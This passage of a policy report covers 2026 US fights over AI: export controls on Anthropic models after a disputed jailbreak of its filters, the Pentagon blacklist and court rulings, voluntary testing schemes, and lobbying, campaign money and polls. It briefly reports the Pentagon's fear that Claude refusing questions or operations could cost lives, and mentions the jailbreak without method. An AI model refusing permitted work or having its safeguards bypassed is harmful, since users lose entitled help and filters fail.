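Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal authority plausible. Individual answers might count as controlled technology if, for example, they contained information needed to make hacking tools. That would justify controls on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which depends on the disputed jailbreak. Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing law had not traditionally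 covered it.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and no court appears to have decided whether access to a hosted model is an export.

### Objections, and the return of the models

Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish". He could not see why a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britons from using American models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The AI critic Gary Marcus expected the order to drive Chinese-born researchers out of American laboratories. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos, saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually.

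In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, describes a familiar trade-off. He recalls that strict American controls on satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop substitutes, but he thinks loose controls let technology leak to China. He also doubts that any technical fix to a model's safeguards will last.

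The order ended in two steps. In late June, Commerce let organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had addressed the risks behind the shutdown. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to Fortune (2026), he said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

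Gioino reports that five weeks later, the Democratic senators who wrote to the administration about its unpredictable AI policy were still asking what standards it used to judge a model a security risk, which agencies decided, and how a company could appeal.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic was already fighting the government in court when the June letter arrived. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he formally did so four days later, on 3 March. The designation let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work.

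In March the government penalised Anthropic for restricting its models too much, and in June it shut the models down because Anthropic restricted them too little. These positions are compatible, since military officers and anonymous members of the public need different limits, but they leave developers with little idea of which safeguards the government will accept.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against a critic, and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which it would have been unlikely to do if it feared sabotage.

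On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore held that the Pentagon did not need to show malice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the government cited. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

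That fear is a sensible reason to buy a different model, but a weaker one to stop contractors from using Claude, especially for work unrelated to operations. The rulings also conflict on motive, although both courts had the same facts. Lin found that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for its public statements, while the appeals court found "no causal connection" and blamed the failed contract talks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

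Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the court is likely to grant a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon can still direct contractors to remove Claude from their work for it, but contractors don't have to act without a written instruction.

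### The voluntary instruments

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which lets developers offer the government early access to their most capable models. The order binds federal agencies but places no duty on developers. It requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to issue binding directives on defending civilian federal systems. The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who hack with AI, and agencies must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

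Some industry officials had wanted a 14-day review period, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), and Trump settled on up to 30 days. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form" but points to substantial processes behind it, including classified tests by the National Security Agency.

The clause against mandatory licensing gave developers less protection than it seemed to. It limits only the section on model access, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Lutnick could therefore use export controls without breaching the order. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. After that, developers may find it hard to decline a voluntary review. The administration also asked OpenAI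 to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and no export order was reported in that case.

On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished the testing framework called for by the June order. It did not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it, so outsiders can't check what the participants have agreed to. Gioino, citing Politico, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and sent edits in late July. The order requires the framework to be voluntary, so a company could presumably ignore it without penalty.

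On 29 September, Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It committed the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord goes further on paper than the June order because it covers how companies run themselves all year, not only in the weeks before a release. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal penalty under the accord.

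### Whether Congress should create the power

Two days before the June letter, Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory third-party tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted the government to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein draws a similar lesson from the shutdown and wants Congress to set standards and a process.

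The best evidence for their view is that the export law fitted the danger poorly. A jailbreak works for anyone who learns it, but the order restricted only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept serving every American, including criminals. A statute written for dangerous models could cover all users and specify what a company must fix to restore access to its model.

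Other critics conclude that the executive already has too much power. Transformer's opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that, in the Pentagon case, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that Hegseth had made his decision before finding reasons for it. They also warned that developers will hesitate to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any limit it dislikes.

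There is strong evidence that officials used these powers without showing their reasons, but weaker evidence that the June order was a punishment. Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, which suggests punishment. However, the government lifted the order after 18 days and also pressed OpenAI to hold back, which weakens that interpretation.

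A new statute alone would not prevent a repeat. The Pentagon acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which already requires the government to follow certain procedures before it excludes a supplier. The Pentagon didn't follow them, and the appeals court called the failure harmless. A power to stop models would need a check that officials can't skip, such as the judge's approval required by Anthropic's draft bill. Getting approval could delay action by days in a real emergency, but in June a judge in a closed hearing could have seen the jailbreak, heard what GPT-5.5 did with the same code, and decided whether Fable added any danger.

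## Regulatory capture, campaign money and public opinion

Many opponents of AI regulation distrust Anthropic's warnings about its own models. They accuse it and other leading companies of exaggerating the risk of catastrophe to win rules that would burden smaller rivals and the makers of open-weight models. Supporters of regulation accuse companies of citing China and innovation to avoid rules.

### The two accusations

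David Sacks was among the first to accuse Anthropic of having "an agenda". On a podcast in May 2025, while he was Trump's AI adviser, he accepted that mass unemployment and loss of control were legitimate worries but said the company hyped them beyond the evidence. In October he called its approach a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, a website sympathetic to him, he attacked a plan for a new body to test models before release. He compared it to the DMV, the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and said the delay would let China win.

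Nvidia's Jensen Huang was milder, saying in a July 2026 interview that some companies hoped the government would create "regulations to their advantage" (Axios *AI+ Government*, 2026). He also urged officials not to base policy on "science fiction". Advocates of open models think those models are the main target. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing for The Blaze, argues that Anthropic's business depends on closed, expensive models, while open-weight models let start-ups innovate without paying Anthropic. Yann LeCun had made a similar accusation over Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers.

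An older economic theory gives them some support. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that rules written for one technology tend to entrench its largest companies. A few firms gain a lot from a favourable rule and lobby hard for it, while the public shares the cost and barely notices. This can happen whether or not the danger is real, and also when large companies want weak rules or none, so the theory supports both accusations equally.

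Anthropic answers that the bills it has supported exempt smaller developers. California's SB 53, for example, applies its main duties only to companies above a revenue threshold. This is a good answer for start-ups that train their own models, but many start-ups build on open-weight models from larger companies and would suffer if a rule stopped those companies from publishing them. None of the three state laws prevents publication. Anthropic's July 2026 proposal to require safety tests of powerful open models might, depending on what happens to a model that fails.

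The opposite accusation is aimed mainly at Leading the Future, the election group backed by Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said the group tried to "intimidate" members of Congress into silence on AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The group replies that it supports a national framework and that no AI law can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. The 60-vote figure is correct, but it doesn't show what the group thinks the framework should require.

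### Telling a warning from a strategy

A company can believe its own warning and still profit from the rule it asks for, so profit alone doesn't show whether the warning is sincere. Better evidence is conduct that would make little sense if the warning were only a tactic. A sincere company should accept some burdens that its competitors don't share, keep its position when doing so hurts its business, and have its lobbyists ask for what its chief executive asks for in public. A rule meant to keep out new competitors should fall hardest on small firms, so it also matters whether the company accepts a revenue threshold that would exempt them.

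These tests assess whether a company believes its own warnings about bioweapons, but they can't show whether those warnings are correct.

Anthropic has sometimes acted against its commercial interests. Amodei said on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks because of security and alignment concerns. Nobody outside the company can check how much of the delay was voluntary, but no law required it. Anthropic also opposed the Illinois liability shield, which would have protected it from lawsuits, and kept its limits on military use after the Pentagon threatened and then blacklisted it. The Pentagon dispute shows that the company will give up business for a principle, but it is weaker evidence about the bioweapons claim because the limits concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons.

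Other parts of Anthropic's record count against it. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Supporting chip controls costs it no sales, and supporting the state laws costs it little because a company of its size can easily afford to publish safety documents. But rules that are cheap to follow also do little to keep rivals out, so its support for the state laws doesn't prove much either way.

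Sacks thinks Anthropic fails the test on private lobbying. In his 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests, government power to stop training and releases, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Sacks asked in reply whether Amodei was "unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for". The draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress does seem weaker than the essay, because the government could stop a model only with a judge's approval and evidence of an imminent risk.

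Anthropic's public and private positions did differ, but the difference doesn't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. A company trying to hold back its competitors would ask for tougher rules in private than in public. Anthropic apparently asked for milder ones, either because it wanted to limit the government's power over it or because it thought a milder bill could pass.

OpenAI's positions have moved further. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, asked for a voluntary partnership in March 2025, and accepted mandatory tests in June 2026. By then California and New York had passed laws, and OpenAI wanted Congress to override them. A company that wanted no rules, or failing that a single mild set, would have acted much the same way. OpenAI may also have changed its mind as its models improved. The Hugging Face breach can't explain the change because it happened a month later.

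OpenAI has also made some sacrifices. It restricted access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra and backed a proposal to put independent evaluators inside companies like itself. Its support for the Illinois liability shield suggests that the company, or at least its lawyers, took the danger of catastrophe seriously and wanted protection from the lawsuits. The shield covered only catastrophes, so it would have been worthless to a company that thought them impossible.

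The evidence for the capture charge against Anthropic is therefore fairly weak. The opposite accusation fits OpenAI's record up to 2025 better than its record since.

### Why a match does not prove capture

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not establish capture. Critics often point to such a match between a law and what a company wanted, but legislators may have had their own reasons for the rule, the company may have changed its position once it saw the rule coming, or the public may have wanted the same thing. For example, the AI executives who asked Congress to require DNA screening wanted a rule for another industry, but biosecurity specialists with no commercial stake wanted it too.

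Showing regulatory capture requires evidence that companies changed a bill's text and that the change made the public worse off. This is hard to show for SB 53. The law suited Anthropic because it requires companies to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic already did. It is also much weaker than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed after industry lobbying. That lobbying probably helped weaken California's rules, but this is capture by companies that wanted less regulation, and Newsom gave other reasons in his veto message.

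### What researchers have measured

Tran and colleagues tested one possible route to regulatory capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can match. They collected comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. After dropping duplicates and comments under two pages, they had 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

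In texts of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except private individuals. Universities, governments, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, whose sources were mostly websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Many associations represent the same companies, which may leave the legal argument to them, so the difference between businesses and other groups is less clear-cut.

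The study counts citations rather than evidence, so a developer that described its own tests in detail but cited nothing would appear to supply no evidence. The researchers didn't examine how commenters used their sources, and many of the cited websites could be anything from technical reports to company blogs. About a fifth of the citations the model extracted were wrong when checked against hand-labelled comments, though this would distort the comparison only if the error rate differed between groups. The proposals also covered AI in general, so the study can't show whether companies support their claims about bioweapons or China better or worse than their other claims.

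Tran and colleagues' data do not justify calling civil society groups "honest brokers" for citing widely. An advocate can cite many sources that all support the same position, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policies the comments supported. Their figures also show that universities cited their own research much more than businesses did (40% of the works they cited, compared with 16%), although the researchers write that businesses do this most often. A few organisations of several kinds did most of the self-citation, with 38 of the 779 commenters accounting for 55% of it.

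The study doesn't measure whether any comment changed a rule, and other research on that question is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite studies which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text.

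Companies can also influence policy in ways that leave no written comment. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts were mainly worried that capture would produce weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The means they named most often was agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials think about. Seventeen interviews can show what well-placed people have noticed but not how common it is, and the experts may share the same suspicions.

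Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge made a related argument in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), which Tran and colleagues summarise as the claim that technical talk about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit the companies. Unlike in Sacks's accusation, the safety talk here serves to prevent binding rules. OpenAI's 2025 offer of voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state laws is a fair example, but Anthropic's calls for mandatory tests would be one only if companies designed their own tests.

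### Lobbyists in Washington

More than a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI at some point in 2025. In *Generative Influence*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 of them, up from 1,332 in 2022. They included any lobbyist whose disclosure forms mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres at least once. Companies and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of lobbyist-client pairings.

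The authors conclude that this surge "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their figures can't show that, because lobbying forms list the subject but not the position taken. The count therefore also includes the lobbyists whom Anthropic paid to ask for regulation. Many of the others had little to do with frontier models. For example, the tax-software company Intuit employed 51 of the lobbyists, more than Amazon. The figures do show that members of Congress hear about AI mostly from businesses.

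A single company's filings are more useful for testing its sincerity. Axios reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. It lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, and also on defence procurement, AI in health care and funding for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. Anthropic was therefore asking for rules while pursuing ordinary business interests. OpenAI spent $1.2 million that quarter, a company record, on subjects that included copyright and cybersecurity.

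### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides worked mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), $25 million of the group's support came from Brockman and his wife, and $100 million came from a venture firm with a large stake in OpenAI. The article adds that OpenAI's head of global policy was reportedly involved in conceiving the group, though OpenAI emphasises that it is independent of the group.

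On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the Public First network. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections, and neither disclosed this until a journalist asked. Most reporters had assumed that the money would pay for election advertisements. It could pay only for work such as educating the public about AI policy, but it may still have helped indirectly by freeing other donors' money for campaigns and by making the group look richer than it was.

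The restriction weakens the claim that Anthropic bought seats in Congress, but Anthropic's silence about it looks bad for a company that asks others to be transparent. Amodei himself gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's employees had also donated more than $880,000 directly to campaigns, and OpenAI's more than $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. These sums are small compared with those of the super PACs, but a candidate can spend direct donations on staff or rallies as well as advertising. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI appeared to work on safety. Employees also objected to Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and he cancelled a second donation of $25 million.

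### What the advertisements said

Few of the advertisements that reporters described were about AI. One praised Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, by quoting Trump's promise that she would "never let you down". Another said that Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, stood up to the big drug companies. The sponsors presumably chose messages to win votes, and a candidate who wins with their help may still feel grateful to them.

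Public First did use China in at least one race. Birnbaum reports in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that the group planned advertisements praising Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for supporting export controls that keep AI chips from China, and others praising Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, for her work on children's safety online. None of these messages was about bioweapons or cyberattacks. Although its donors fear catastrophe, the group evidently thought voters would respond better to messages about China and children's safety.

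### Who won

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, of whom ten won (59%). Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 won (85%), though NDTV Profit published these figures with two races still uncalled. The success rates aren't comparable because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. It lost most of its competitive races, according to WIRED reporting cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The table shows some of the contests these two outlets describe. Guardrails Alliance, which appears twice, is a pro-safety group with support from technology workers.

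| Candidate | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democratic House primary, New York | Public First, $15 million for; Leading the Future, $8 million against | Lost |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, more than $4.1 million for | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana House | Leading the Future, more than $500,000 for; Guardrails Alliance, more than $1 million against | Lost |
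| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina House | Leading the Future, more than $500,000 for | Lost |
| Jimmy Gomez, Democrat, California House | Guardrails Alliance, more than $1 million against | Lost |
| Byron Donalds, Republican, Florida governor | Leading the Future, more than $2 million for | Won |

Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost even though his supporters outspent his opponents. His defeat was the industry's best-known success, but it also prompted safety advocates to give more. Graham, Flint and Buckhout also lost, but they were Republicans in a very bad year for their party and might have lost without any AI money in their races. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's, but nobody has shown that either needed the help.

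The winning candidates may also disappoint their donors. Donalds supports state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the group's top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Still, a donor needs fewer allies in office to block a bill than to pass one, because a bill can fail in either chamber or be vetoed.

The AI groups were not the biggest spenders. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

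### Philanthropists and journalists

Opponents of regulation complain that wealthy donors have created much of the concern about AI safety. The complaint has some basis. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy with close ties to executives at Anthropic and other AI companies, has funded safety groups for years. Wilcox writes that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, helps to fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The centre has placed reporters in newsrooms including the Guardian and Fast Company, and gives institutions grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more.

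Moskovitz therefore had a financial interest in Anthropic while helping pay for journalism about its industry, and readers should know that. But Wilcox doesn't identify a story that the funding distorted. Donations also don't explain why people who make money from AI have supported the cause. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving because he feared Leading the Future would frighten politicians into silence, as he thought crypto money had done in 2024.

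Donors to safety groups also disagree with the companies. AP reports that a new organisation called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, is unlikely to welcome this.

### What the public says about China

In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

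The race argument gets more public support when it is presented without a trade-off. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16 to 18 September, most people thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, but many also wanted to slow development, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). It would be hard to do both unless China slowed down too.

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful AI development to manage risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. The wording may have favored that answer, because "careful" is an attractive word and the only benefit mentioned for the alternative was beating rivals.

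In an earlier poll, conducted in September 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, YouGov asked 1,118 Americans in five different ways whether it was better for the United States to build superhuman AI than for China to do so. A majority rejected the idea each time, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. Agreement across five wordings is more convincing than a single answer, but the institute advocates regulation, and the poll is three years old.

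None of these polls measures how an argument affects people's opinions. To measure that, a researcher would have to give randomly chosen respondents a message about China or bioweapons, give the others no message, and compare their answers. Public First and Leading the Future have good reason to run such experiments privately before they buy advertisements, but they are not obliged to publish the results.

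### Data centres, jobs and misuse

In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but they may have had very different harms in mind. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that in the CBS exit poll, AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and large majorities opposed having one in their own community. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites exit polling in which 56% said that "AI and data centers" together were crucial or a major factor. Voters could have given that answer because they were angry about electricity prices or because they feared a pandemic.

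Votes on data centres are also a poor guide to opinion on frontier models. Forty-three cities voted for restrictions, but the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and that the measures ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The institute favours light regulation, but its caution is reasonable because a voter can oppose a nearby data centre without having an opinion on safety tests.

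Polls that ask about one worry at a time are clearer. In August 2025, 71% of the 4,446 adults in Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61% were concerned about its electricity use. More, 77%, worried that someone could use AI to cause political chaos, which is a kind of misuse but closer to faked videos than to weapons.

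The CBS survey of September 2026 is the best evidence of public opinion on AI misuse in general. Most respondents worried that AI would harm people on its own, and a larger share worried that people would use it to harm others. This suggests that the public shares the basic fear behind the bioweapons and cyberattack arguments, though the question didn't mention either danger, and some respondents may have been thinking of fraud.

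Politicians have little reason to keep these worries apart. In November 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called bioweapons and cyberattacks a "very urgent matter" in a video that also covered electricity bills, privacy and workers, according to CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action*. Combining these issues could win more support for rules on frontier models. It could also produce a majority that would be satisfied once Congress acted on electricity bills, even if it passed no rules on frontier models.
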